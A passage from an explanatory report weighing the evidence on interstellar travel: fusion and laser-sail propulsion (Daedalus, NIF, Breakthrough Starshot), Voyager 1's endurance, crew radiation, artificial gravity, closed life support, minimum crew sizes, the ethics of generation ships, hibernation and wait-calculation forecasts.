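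The engine would fire 250 fuel pellets a second for four years, or about 30 billion pellets. Powerful beams would compress and heat each pellet until it fused, and a magnetic field would direct the debris out of the back. The pellets would contain deuterium and helium-3. If they held equal numbers of atoms of each, the rocket would need about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3. Miners could extract some from the surface of the Moon, where the solar wind has deposited it.

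The nearest thing to this engine on Earth is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which uses 192 laser beams to fuse one pellet at a time. It set its record on 7 April 2025, when a laser pulse of 2.08 million joules yielded 8.6 million joules, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that the record still stood in early 2026. The table compares NIF with the first stage of Daedalus, generously assuming that NIF fires twice a day and matches its record every time.

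| | Daedalus | NIF | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per pellet | 170 billion joules | 8.6 million joules | 20,000 times |
| Pellets per day | 21.6 million | 2 | 11 million times |
| Average fusion power | 42 trillion watts | 200 watts | 200 billion times |

The Daedalus engine would release energy at about twice the rate the whole world now uses it, while the National Ignition Facility's average output would power a couple of incandescent light bulbs.

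The firing rate is a poor guide to what lasers could do, because the laboratory built NIF for weapons research, which doesn't need rapid fire. Energy per pellet is a better measure, and it has been rising. The previous record, from February 2024, was 5.2 million joules. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, Brunton (2026) expects an upgraded NIF to start work in 2032 and to exceed 30 million joules. Brunton also looks ahead to a successor in the 2040s that would exceed 200 million. Each Daedalus pellet would still have to release up to 850 times as much energy as one of the successor's. The upgraded NIF and its successor would also fuse deuterium with tritium, which is easier than fusing the fuel Daedalus would use.

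The table leaves out damage to the equipment. Debris has recently been damaging the glass that NIF's beams pass through, and the laboratory has had to cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 million joules while crews refurbish the one-tonne modules that hold the glass. NIF needs these repairs even though it fires only once or twice a day, and a Daedalus engine would have to fire 30 billion times with no maintenance staff.

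### Breakthrough Starshot

The investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot in New York in April 2016, with Stephen Hawking and Dyson beside him, and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* (2025) describes the plan. A rocket would carry a batch of craft into space, each about as heavy as a paperclip and attached to a sail four metres wide. A 100-gigawatt laser beam from the ground would hit one of the sails about 60,000 km from Earth and accelerate it to 0.2c in ten minutes. The craft would fly past Proxima about 20 years later and send back its observations.

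The project's scientists listed around 30 problems to solve before anyone could launch. Most of them concerned the laser, the sail or the link back to Earth.

The laser would be an array of about 100 million small lasers, because no single laser could be powerful enough. Their light waves have to stay in step to combine into one beam, which laboratories have managed with tens of lasers. James Benford, a physicist who led Starshot's sail team for several years, estimates in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) that the size and power of the required array are about 100,000 times beyond the present state of the art. The array would also have to correct for the shimmering of the atmosphere millions of times a second, using light from a laser beacon on a satellite. A ten-minute launch would take about 17 gigawatt-hours of light. A normal grid couldn't supply the energy that fast, so the site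 would need an enormous energy store.

Cost is as big an obstacle as control. Kelvin Long, an aerospace engineer who joined the project early, told Scientific American that laser power now costs about $100 per watt and must fall to between one and five cents. At the present price, 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. At Long's target it would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. Benford thinks that cutting the price by a factor of 100 to 1,000 would bring the cost of the whole system down to about $10 billion, and hopes that demand from other uses of lasers, such as self-driving cars, will lower the price that far by 2040 or 2050.

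The sail must be highly reflective and extremely light. A sheet four metres wide should weigh about a gram, or less than 0.1 grams per square metre, which is under a thousandth of the figure for the solar sails that have flown. The team's leading candidate is silicon nitride, a hard ceramic that engineers can make in sheets less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At the time of the article, they had joined such sheets into larger pieces only at millimetre scale.

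Even a perfect sheet could slide off the beam. A sail can veer away within milliseconds, but at 60,000 km light takes 0.4 seconds to reach it and return, too long for anyone on the ground to correct the drift, so the sail has to steer itself. One solution is a cone, since light striking its sloping sides pushes it back towards the centre of the beam. Benford and colleagues showed this in the early 2000s with microwaves and a carbon cone 5 cm wide. Another is a flat sheet with a fine surface pattern that scatters light sideways, so that the sheet behaves as though it were curved. Grover Swartzlander's group has studied this in theory and tested it in the laboratory. A flat sheet is easier to make, but the pattern adds weight. Spinning the sail about 100 times a second would help keep it from crumpling or tilting.

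A University of Sydney group found that a sail pushed back towards the centre by these restoring forces tends to overshoot and swing from side to side. The group worked on the problem without Starshot funding.

Long called communication the "elephant in the room" because early research gave it too little attention. Milner wanted video or high-resolution pictures. Mason Peck, an engineer at Cornell, told Scientific American that even a single bit would be worth having, such as a yes or no on whether a planet's air contains a certain amount of oxygen. The project settled on 100 kilobytes, about one small photograph, which might take decades to arrive. Slower probes would make sending data easier. According to Benford, the speed of the cheapest design for a given mass is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the mass, so a probe flying half as fast could be 16 times as heavy and carry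 a much better transmitter, though its trip would take about 43 years instead of 21.

Zachary Manchester, now at Carnegie Mellon University, developed satellites similar to the planned craft, each the size of a postage stamp. About 100 burned up in 2014 when a fault kept them from leaving their carrier. In 2019 he released 105 into Earth orbit and showed that they could communicate with one another. They had no sails and moved at ordinary orbital speed.

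Work on sails has continued without Starshot. In 2025 Lior Michaeli and colleagues at Caltech measured the push of laser light on a silicon nitride membrane held by tiny springs. The membrane was 50 nanometres thick and 40 micrometres across, a hundred-thousandth of the width of Starshot's sail. In the same year Richard Norte's group at Delft University of Technology, with colleagues at Brown University, made a much larger sheet, 6 cm across and 200 nanometres thick. They pierced it with more than a billion tiny holes, a pattern known as a photonic crystal, which made it lighter and more reflective. It would still take thousands of these sheets to cover one sail. Bailer-Jones cites photonic crystals as an example of recent progress towards a suitable sail material.

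### The dispute over Starshot's outcome

By 2025 the Starshot team had put the programme "on hold" and was trying to pass parts of it to others, its executive director, Pete Worden, wrote to Scientific American. Some of the scientists involved had heard nothing for two years. The magazine called the plan abandoned and presented it as a warning about relying on billionaires to fund science.

Benford replied in March 2026 that Starshot had neither failed nor been cancelled, and that its leaders had paused it in 2024 to restructure it and look for wider support. Its first phase was only meant to look for "show-stoppers", problems that would rule the idea out, and to find out whether they had credible solutions. Benford says the phase did this and produced about 50 papers.

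They also disagree about how much the project spent. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired it, estimated that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. His own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford calls the $4.5 million total absurd for eight years of work by so many people, and estimates $25 million once meetings, advisers and staff are included. The estimates may differ partly because Lubin was counting contracts. Neither figure comes from published accounts, and on either one, at least three-quarters of the $100 million never arrived.

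Benford complains that the magazine spoke mostly to people who had left early or played minor parts. His complaint is only partly fair, because Worden and the project's other leading scientist, Avi Loeb, declined to be interviewed, and the article quotes Peck, whom Benford lists among the main contributors. The project's final report, dated September 2023, might settle some of the argument, but it remains unpublished.

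The two accounts hardly differ on the engineering. The magazine also reported that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. Despite the talk of success, Benford places the results at level 2 of the nine-level scale that engineers use for technology readiness, which means that somebody has worked out a concept but has not yet shown by experiment that it works. The first phase succeeded by a modest standard, because the teams found no reason to give up. They left the experiments that might have revealed one to a second phase, which nobody has funded.

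### Cancelled projects as evidence

Orion ended because of a treaty and because NASA didn't want it, Starshot stopped when its funding ended, and Daedalus was only ever a study. None of the three is evidence that interstellar travel is impossible, because no one built the crucial part of any of them and found that a law of nature kept it from working.

The record shows how hard it is to keep a sponsor for as long as the work takes. Milner had hoped to launch within 20 years. Long came to think that 30 or 40 was more likely, and Lubin expects 30 to 50 years of work on the scale of "a Manhattan Project on steroids". Scientific American also mentions three earlier efforts, the government-backed 100 Year Starship and the private Tau Zero Foundation and Project Icarus, none of which achieved much. Sponsors lose patience partly because the work is so difficult, since a sponsor who could see a launch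 ten years off would have more reason to stay. The end of these projects therefore lends some support to the claim that interstellar flight is impractical for decades, but almost none to the claim that it will never happen.

Impatience can also be reasonable. Edwin Turner, a Princeton astrophysicist who worked on Starshot, doubts the usual comparison between interstellar missions and medieval cathedrals, whose builders began work that their great-grandchildren would finish. Building methods hardly changed over those centuries, so early work kept its value. Technology now changes so fast that an early start may be wasted, which also affects the choice of launch date.

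### Voyager 1 and the lifetime of machines

NASA has been much more patient with craft that are already flying. It still spends $5 million to $7 million a year on the two Voyagers (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). Voyager 1's builders designed it to last five years (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Holding Their Breath*), but it has been working for 49, longer than the 43 years a craft at 0.1c would take to reach Proxima.

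Voyager 1 has deteriorated over its long flight. Its electricity comes from the heat of decaying plutonium, and the supply falls by about 4 watts a year. The mission team has switched off most of the ten instruments, some because their work at the planets was done and others to save power. In September 2026 engineers switched from three devices that help keep the craft warm to others that use less power, making all the changes at once so that nothing would freeze. This saved them from having to switch off another instrument as early as the summer of 2027, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Blocked thrusters may end the mission before a lack of power does. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates the probe, told Foust that a diaphragm in a fuel tank is breaking up and could block the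 thrusters that keep the antenna pointing at Earth.

In October 2026 Voyager 1 fell silent for 48 hours and then resumed contact by itself. One group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had taken over, as the probe's fault-protection software is meant to ensure. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November the team learned that the probe had stopped sending science and engineering data. It was still transmitting a carrier signal, the radio wave in which the data is normally encoded. Engineers were still looking for the cause on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). They had seen a similar problem in November 2023, traced it to an onboard computer and restored normal science operations by June 2024.

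Voyager 1 is good evidence that electronics, radio and thrusters can work for half a century in deep space, but weaker evidence that a starship could. Most of its recoveries relied on engineers on Earth. A repair that needs ten exchanges of messages takes 20 days with Voyager 1 but would take 85 years with a probe at Proxima. A speck of dust would also hit a starship travelling at 0.1c with three million times the energy it would have at Voyager 1's speed. Some other probes fell silent sooner, Pioneer 11 after 22 years and Pioneer 10 after nearly 31.

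Little new evidence of this kind will arrive soon. New Horizons will probably run short of power before it reaches interstellar space, and Foust reports that NASA has no successor in development.

There is no comparable record for a voyage of several centuries, and Voyager's power source would not be enough. The plutonium it uses loses half its heat every 88 years. About 70% of the heat would remain after a 43-year trip, but less than 4% would remain after the 425 years a ship at 0.01c needs to reach Proxima. Such a ship would need another source of power, probably a reactor, and some way to replace worn-out parts. A crew could do the repairs, but the ship would then have to keep the crew alive.

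## Evidence on human crews and generation ships

Premise 2, that humans cannot live through a trip to another star, depends on the speed of the ship. At 0.1c, someone who left at 25 could reach Proxima Centauri at about 70, so the crew would not need to have children on the way. At 0.01c, the trip would take 425 years, and only distant descendants of the first passengers would arrive. A ship for this longer trip, called a generation ship, would have to block radiation, provide artificial gravity and recycle air, water and food for about 17 generations. Nobody has tested any of these systems in space for even one generation.

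### Cosmic radiation

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei moving at nearly the speed of light. They damage DNA and raise the risk of cancer. Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field stop most of them, but a ship between the stars has neither.

NASA measured the radiation inside a crew capsule in late 2022, when it sent its Orion spacecraft around the Moon with instruments and dummies in place of astronauts. George, Gaza and colleagues (2024), in *Space radiation measurements during the Artemis I lunar mission*, report a dose of 0.96 to 1.24 millisieverts (mSv) a day. The millisievert is a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does. The dose on the International Space Station, which the Earth's magnetic field partly protects, is 0.68 mSv a day, and the average in Germany is 0.006 mSv a day.

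NASA limits its astronauts to a career radiation dose of 600 mSv, to keep the added risk of dying of cancer to about 3%. At Orion's rates, a traveller would reach that limit in 16 to 21 months and receive 25 to 32 times the limit over 43 years. The true dose would be higher, because the solar wind deflects many of the weaker cosmic rays before they get near Earth.

A little extra shielding does little to reduce the radiation dose. In the Orion spacecraft, an increase of about 80% in the mass around a detector reduced the dose by only about 30%. In the journal of the US National Space Society, Al Globus and Joe Strout recommend a limit of 20 mSv a year for people who live in space permanently. Orion's dose rates are equivalent to 350 to 450 mSv a year, so a ship would have to cut the dose about twentyfold to meet that limit.

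The known way to shield a crew from radiation is to surround them with a great deal of mass. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for 100,000 people that weighs 10 million tonnes without its propellant, over 90% of it shielding. It suggests surrounding the living quarters with the deuterium the ship will burn to slow down, since that fuel isn't needed until the last years of the voyage. The crew would then lose their shield as they arrived, and the ship would need machinery to move the fuel to the engine. Charles Stross told Beckstead that he was sceptical of magnetic shields, which he recalled would need millions of amps. He saw no clear reason why a thick shell would fail for a colony that stays put, but every tonne of shell makes a starship harder to propel.

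### Weightlessness and reproduction

Weightless astronauts lose more than 1% of the bone in their hips each month unless they exercise hard. The Russian physician Valeri Polyakov made the longest single spaceflight, 437 days in 1994 and 1995, and he walked after landing. Someone who grew up in weightlessness might fare much worse.

Rotation is the standard way to provide artificial gravity. People on the inside of a spinning cylinder feel pressed against the wall with an acceleration of ω²r, where ω is the spin rate in radians per second and r is the radius. Two turns a minute produce normal Earth gravity at a radius of 224 metres, and four turns a minute produce it at 56 metres. Early designs were large because fast spin makes people dizzy when they turn their heads. *Space Settlement An Easier Way* argues that permanent settlers could adapt to faster rotation than designers once assumed,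 so a habitat about 100 metres across would be large enough.

Of all the obstacles to a crewed voyage, weightlessness has the best-supported solution, which is to rotate the spacecraft. No one has lived in a rotating spacecraft, but Japanese researchers tested the effect on mice in 2016. They kept the mice on the space station for 35 days, half of them weightless and half in a centrifuge at Earth gravity. The centrifuge largely prevented the loss of bone and muscle.

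Evidence about reproduction is much thinner. Four medaka, a small Japanese fish, mated aboard the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1994, and some of their eggs hatched in orbit. No mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. When Soviet scientists flew male and female rats together in 1979, none gave birth. Rats that flew in the middle of pregnancy delivered live pups after landing. More recently, Teruhiko Wakayama's group in Japan grew mouse embryos on the space station for four days, to the stage just before they implant in the womb. The group also produced healthy pups from freeze-dried sperm that had spent nearly six years in orbit.

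If weightlessness caused the rats' failure, a spinning ship might avoid it, but radiation would remain. A detector placed where the uterus would be in one of Orion's dummies recorded 10 milligrays (mGy, a measure of absorbed energy, before any weighting for harm) in 25 days. That is about 147 mGy a year, 22 times the limit of 6.6 mGy a year that Globus and Strout recommend for pregnant women.

### Closed life support

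The largest trial of a sealed ecosystem was Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass building in the Arizona desert. It enclosed a small rainforest, a savannah, a marsh, a desert, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years.

Over the first 16 months, the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14.5%, which is like living at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich farm soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The microbes gave off an equal amount of carbon dioxide, which would have revealed the cause, but the building's bare concrete absorbed it. The crew grew more than four-fifths of their food but were hungry much of the time and lost about 16% of their weight on average. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out.

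The oxygen loss in Biosphere 2 suggests that a small closed ecosystem goes wrong quickly and for reasons its designers did not foresee. It is weaker evidence that closed ecosystems fail, though critics often cite it as proof. The Earth's atmosphere holds so much oxygen that a similar imbalance would take far longer to matter than the months it took in Biosphere 2. The engineers found the fault and sealed the concrete, and a second crew needed no added oxygen in 1994, though it stayed only six months.

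Smaller and simpler systems have run more smoothly. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) reports that the Soviet BIOS project in Krasnoyarsk ran closed for 180 days and China's Yuegong-1 for a full year, although the BIOS crew also ate food from outside. Yuegong-1's operators said it recycled about 98% of its materials.

A ship would not need to recycle everything. A person uses roughly 5 kg of food, oxygen and drinking water a day. If 2% of that were lost for good, each place aboard would need about 16 tonnes of spare supplies over 425 years, or 16,000 tonnes for a crew of 1,000. That is heavy, but much lighter than the shielding. Leaks are less dangerous than slow changes, such as a nutrient building up in the wrong place, a crop disease or the loss of a pollinator. A one-year trial can miss such problems if they take thirty years to appear.

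Farmland also affects the ship's size. Hein and colleagues cite a calculation by astrophysicist Frédéric Marin's team that 500 people eating a mixed diet with meat and dairy would need 0.45 square kilometres, or 900 square metres each. Biosphere 2's farm had roughly 250 square metres per person. A cylinder spinning twice a minute needs a radius of 224 metres to simulate Earth's gravity, and it would have to be 320 metres long to fit 0.45 square kilometres of farmland on its inner surface.

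Suppose that five tonnes of shielding per square metre were enough, half the mass of the air above each square metre of ground at sea level. The cylinder would need 3.8 million tonnes, and at 0.01c the shield alone would have as much kinetic energy as the world now uses in nearly 30 years. Stacked farms and a diet without meat would reduce both figures considerably.

### The smallest viable crew

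Published estimates of how many people must set out range from about 80 to 44,000. The lowest come from the anthropologist John Moore, who adapted a program he had used to study how bands of hunter-gatherers spread across the Earth. He concluded that 80 to 150 people could avoid inbreeding for several centuries.

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) uses a program called HERITAGE to follow every simulated person through each year of a voyage. The program pairs people at random, checks whether they are too closely related, and draws births, accidents and deaths by chance. The simulated ship holds 500 people and travels at 200 km/s, so it takes 6,300 years to reach Proxima. Marin and Beluffi ran each starting crew through 100 voyages and counted how many of those voyages arrived.

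Every crew died out under fixed rules that allowed each woman about two children between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 lasted about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300 of the voyage. Some people are infertile and some die young, so an average allowance of two children per woman is too low to replace the population. Marin and Beluffi then made the rules adaptive, so that women could have about three children each until the ship was 90% full, after which no one could conceive until deaths made room. They also widened the childbearing ages to 32–40 and forbade matches between known relatives. Under these rules, about half the crews of 50 succeeded, as did 94% to 98% of the crews of 68 and all the crews of 98.

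Marin and Beluffi call their figure of 98 crew members a lower limit, and it is less secure than it looks. A hundred successes in a hundred runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The model also includes only one catastrophe, which kills 30% of the crew in the year 2500, long after the ship has filled. If half the crew died soon after launch, 49 people would remain, close to the number at which only half the missions succeeded.

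The anthropologist Cameron Smith reached a figure hundreds of times as large for a much shorter trip. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a 150-year voyage, and advised taking 40,000.

| | Marin and Beluffi | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Length of voyage | 6,300 years | 150 years |
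| Aim | The fewest people who can leave and still have healthy descendants arrive | A large, healthy population on arrival |
| Method | Simulated lives, with births controlled every year | Population genetics, with wild animals as a guide |
| Disasters | One, in the year 2500, killing 30% | At least one severe disaster within five generations |
| Mutation, selection and drift | Left out | Included |
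| Starting crew | 98 | 14,000 to 44,000 |

Genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants from a small population, explains little of the gap. A population loses 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity each generation, where N is the effective number of people breeding. If N is 250 on a ship of 500, the loss is 1% over Smith's five generations but about 30% over the 175 generations of Marin and Beluffi's voyage. Drift is therefore a minor problem on the voyage for which Smith recommends 40,000 people, but Marin and Beluffi's simulation leaves it out, which is a serious omission over so many generations.

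Smith's number is so high mainly because, according to Hein and colleagues, he worked backwards from an arriving population of about 10,000, a typical size for a human breeding population and close to the natural minimum for many vertebrates. He also expected disasters, and a ship's crew, unlike a band of hunter-gatherers, can't move away from a famine or find partners in the next valley. *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* quotes him asking in a talk, "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" In simulations that a colleague ran for him, about 2,000 people could last for centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) gives his minimum as 10,000, perhaps in five ships of 2,000.

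Smith and Marin later co-wrote *World ships*, which recommends modules of about 1,000 people, each like a farming village. Several would travel together, so people could marry someone from another module, and a module could close itself off from a disease. This is a reasonable compromise, since modules can protect against a local disaster at less cost than a single crew of 40,000. It also shows that genetics is not the hard part of the voyage, as frozen sperm and eggs would add diversity for almost no mass.

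### The population an industrial economy needs

A crew large enough to stay healthy may still be too small to maintain its ship. In 2010 Stross estimated that keeping present technology going takes between 100 million and one billion people, as Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes him arguing that civil aviation alone may need half a million specialists, and that a niche with only 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, which takes teachers and a university. Stross told Beckstead that a colony able to replace industrial civilisation would need at least hundreds of thousands of people.

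Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* reaches a figure of about 600 million by adding the population of the United States to the number of foreign workers who supply it. That many people would be enough, since such an economy more or less exists, but the figure is weak evidence of the minimum. A ship would not need people to run airlines or oil wells, and it could carry designs, spare parts and machine tools from Earth.

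A generation ship would have to keep the ability to repair itself. Hein and colleagues report a model in which a very large ship must replace three parts a second to be 99.99% reliable, or about 40 billion parts in 425 years. Even 85% reliability would require replacing one part every 20 seconds. They consider this beyond a human crew and conclude that an automated system with advanced AI would have to do the repairs.

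A crew might also lose skills. In the discussion of Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), which took up Stross's question, one commenter thought a crew could relearn any skill it needed from its records. Others doubted that documents are enough without living experts to pass on the subtleties. The title refers to a disputed theory that Tasmanians lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because their population was too small to maintain every craft. A starship crew would at least receive lessons from Earth by radio, though answers to its questions would take years.

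Stross's figures apply most strongly to a colony that must survive permanently without Earth's support. They are less decisive for the voyage, because automation can replace many of the specialists. But relying more on machines also weakens the case for sending a crew.

### Kim Stanley Robinson's ecological objection

In Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*, the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, whose book *Aurora* describes a failing generation ship, argues that a ship must be large enough to hold a working ecosystem but small enough to reach a useful speed, and that no size may satisfy both. Small islands lose species, and a ship would be more isolated than any island. Human health also depends on bacteria that evolved with us on Earth, and nobody can know in advance which of the planet's conditions they need.

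His point about size is weaker than his point about ecology. He says that a larger ship needs proportionally more fuel to slow down and calls this a vicious circle, but proportional growth is the benign case. Doubling a ship's mass doubles its fuel and leaves the mass ratio the same. A large ship also needs less shielding per person, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Cost limits the size of a ship well before the rocket equation does. (Robinson also says that the star Tau Ceti is 100 billion times as far away as the Moon. The right figure is about 300 million.)

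The ecological argument is harder to answer, because only an ecosystem of the right size that had worked for a very long time would answer it well. Robinson calls the project "not an outright impossibility" and sets three conditions: a sustainable civilisation on Earth, robotic exploration of the destination, and long practice in an ark orbiting the Sun, where people could make repairs. He expects these preparations to take centuries, so his position supports the claim that human settlement of other star systems is impractical for that long, but not that it is impossible for ever.

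### Ed Regis's objection

The science writer Ed Regis is far more hostile to crewed starflight. In *Interstellar Travel as Delusional Fantasy* (2015), he calls it a "pathological technology" whose supporters play down its dangers. The dangers he lists include collisions, epidemics, failed machinery, boredom, religious fanaticism, mutiny and civil war, all on a ship that no one could leave or rescue. If the crew survived, they might find hostile aliens at their destination. He asks what the point would be, since neither the people who boarded nor those who paid for the voyage would live to see the ship arrive.

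The collision argument depends on very high speeds. Regis cites a study in which a small particle hits a ship travelling near the speed of light with the force of a hydrogen bomb. At 0.01c, an object would have to weigh about a tonne to release as much energy as a one-megaton bomb. Objects that large must be extremely rare between the stars, although nobody has counted them.

The social dangers Regis describes are real, but he does not estimate how likely they are, and he concedes that describing life aboard is "an exercise in guesswork". Societies on Earth suffer from all of these dangers and usually recover. A ship would be less able to recover, since a riot that damaged the air supply could kill everyone. That is a good reason to divide a crew among several vessels. Regis is also right that some enthusiasts claim too much. He quotes Smith calling a space ark "technologically inevitable",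 a claim that nothing in the genetics supports.

### The consent of people born aboard

Robinson observes that the first generation might volunteer for what amounts to an experiment, but their descendants "would not have". The ship's population would have to stay between a minimum and a maximum, so people could not freely choose whether to have children, and many jobs would be compulsory. He expects something close to a totalitarian state. This might involve rules like Marin and Beluffi's, under which who may conceive depends on a yearly count.

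Hein and colleagues think this view is too pessimistic. They argue that the passengers would be like families in a small town, and that most would not think of themselves as a crew on a mission. Every society has customs that limit births. The average early farming village in their survey had about 1,000 people, and many such villages lasted for centuries. Unlike a ship, though, those villages had neighbours, and an unhappy villager could leave.

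Two arguments suggest that launching a generation ship does not wrong the people born aboard, but neither settles the matter. The first is that no one consents to being born, and parents have always taken children to places the children did not choose. The second, known as the non-identity problem, is that the people born aboard would never have existed if the ship had stayed at home, so as long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the launch made them worse off. But parents can wrong a child by creating it for a life of forced labour, even if the child is glad to be alive. A reader of Centauri Dreams who had spent a year on a warship, and loved the work, wrote that an order to do it for life would have led to mutiny "on the spot".

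The objection is strongest against a cramped ship with a minimal crew and weakest against a large one with real choices about work, family and where to live. This is a reason to build heavier ships, which need more energy. The objection does not apply to a crew that travels at 0.1c and has no children on the way.

### Project Hyperion and the Chrysalis design

In 2025 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a group based in Britain, announced the winners of a contest to design a generation ship's habitat. According to Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025), the habitat had to house 1,000 people, give or take 500, for 250 years, with gravity from rotation, reliable life support and a way to hand down knowledge.

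The winner, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 km long, made of layers that rotate around a common axis. The layer nearest the core holds farms and samples of the Earth's biomes. Shared spaces, homes and workplaces lie further out, and the outermost layer is for storage. Walters writes in *Discover* that it could carry 2,400 people, more than the brief asked for. Its fusion engines would burn deuterium and helium-3 and take it to Proxima in about 400 years at 0.01c. Before departure, three or four generations would live in sealed habitats in Antarctica, so that the passengers would come from a community used to isolation. They would also speak an artificial language. The jury praised the structure and the radiation protection but thought the cultural side needed more work.

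The design assumes the two hardest problems are solved. Centauri Dreams says of the 400-year figure that "We might well have said 600. Or 4,000", because no one has an engine for such a ship. The team also specifies an acceleration of a tenth of Earth gravity. At Project Daedalus's exhaust velocity, that would require about 5 megawatts of engine power per kilogram of ship, roughly 500 times the power needed to reach the same speed over fifty years. A gentler start would add little time to the four-century voyage.

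The Chrysalis design also assumes that life support can recycle every chemical in a closed loop, which no trial has done for more than about a year. According to another prize-winning team, the competition rules required technology at readiness level 2, which is an untested stage. James Benford places Breakthrough Starshot's results at the same level. The competition is useful for listing what a ship must contain, but it isn't evidence that one would work. Centauri Dreams reports that Les Johnson of NASA thinks the technology for a crewed starship is perhaps 100 to 200 years away.

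### Human hibernation

A crew that slept through the voyage would need far less food and living space, and nobody would have to be born aboard. Many mammals survive winter by letting their metabolism and body temperature fall, and one hibernator, the fat-tailed dwarf lemur, is a primate like us.

In 2020, groups in Japan and the United States identified brain cells in mice that bring on a hibernation-like state when stimulated. In 2023, a team at Washington University in St Louis induced this state with ultrasound from outside the skull and kept mice in it for a day. The technique also lowered the temperature of rats, which do not hibernate naturally. This suggests that other mammals might retain some of the mechanism, though a mouse's small body cools much more easily than a person's.

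Doctors already cool some patients by a few degrees, usually for a day or so, under sedation and intensive care. Hein and colleagues wrote in 2020 that full stasis had lasted less than an hour. They expect sleepers would have to wake from time to time, and they rank a sleeper ship below a generation ship for safety because no one knows the side effects. Hibernation would also have to slow ageing to be useful on a voyage of centuries. If it slowed ageing tenfold, a sleeper would age about 43 years on a 425-year voyage, but nobody has shown anything like that slowing in a human.

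*Evaluation of deep space exploration risks and mitigations against radiation and microgravity* lists hibernation among possible defences against radiation, because hibernating animals seem to tolerate it better. But a hibernating crew would still absorb radiation for the whole voyage. Hibernation is more promising for a trip to Mars, where a few months of sleep would save supplies, than for one to Proxima.

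### From short trials to long voyages

Biosphere 2's two-year run was less than half a percent of the time a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need to reach the nearest star. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. It recycles about 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth, its crews usually go home after about six months, and it orbits inside the Earth's magnetic field. Short flights beyond that field provide little evidence about harms that develop slowly. ANSTO, Australia's nuclear science organisation, says the ten-day Artemis II flight around the Moon cannot settle the risks of late cancer, heart disease or damage to the brain and reproductive system.

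Trials like these can expose a bad design quickly, as Biosphere 2 did, but showing that a design is reliable takes much longer. If a habitat runs without a fatal failure, its true annual failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of years it has run. After 26 years, the rate could be more than 10% a year. For a ship to have a 95% chance of lasting 425 years, the rate must be below about 0.012% a year. Demonstrating that would take some 25,000 habitat-years without a disaster, such as 100 habitats running for 250 years each. Demonstrating an even chance of lasting that long would take about 1,800 habitat-years, such as ten habitats running for 180 years each. Both figures assume that old habitats fail no more often than new ones.

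The only plausible way to collect that much experience is for large numbers of people to live in space near the Sun first, where help can reach them. No trial so far has found a biological barrier to this, although pregnancy remains untested. If people live that way for generations, some of them will already have the kind of life a generation ship offers.

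## Forecasts from past growth in speed and energy

The claim that interstellar travel is centuries away is usually based on past growth in speed or energy use. Forecasters measure the rate of growth, assume it will continue, and calculate when speed or energy use will be high enough for a starship. The dates in the best-known forecasts of this kind range from about 2190 to 2640.

Growth also makes it hard to decide when to leave. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years travelling to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships. In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy calls this problem the incentive trap. A civilisation may keep putting off its first voyage as long as the travellers expect a faster ship to overtake them.

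### The wait calculation

Suppose that a trip would take T₀ years in today's fastest ship, and that the speed of ships grows at a rate g a year. A ship that leaves after t years needs T₀ × e^(−gt) years for the trip, so it arrives t + T₀ × e^(−gt) years from now. Waiting one more year costs a year and shortens the trip by g times its length. The wait is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a year, so the earliest arrival goes to the ship that leaves when:

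- g × trip time = 1, or trip time = 1/g

Solving for the departure date gives:

- wait = (1/g) × ln(g × T₀)

If speed grows by 1% a year, the best time to leave is when the trip takes about 100 years. A ship that leaves then overtakes every earlier ship, and no later ship catches it. If the trip already takes less than 1/g years, where g is the annual growth rate, there is no reason to wait.

At speeds well below that of light, the best trip time depends only on g, the annual growth rate of ship speed, and equals 1/g years. A more distant star requires a longer wait, until ships are fast enough to reach it in the same time. Slower growth means leaving in a slower ship, because a faster one would take too long to develop.

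### Kennedy's trip to Barnard's Star

Kennedy calculated the best time to leave for Barnard's Star, the target of Project Daedalus. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, or 2641, and the journey will take 145 years.

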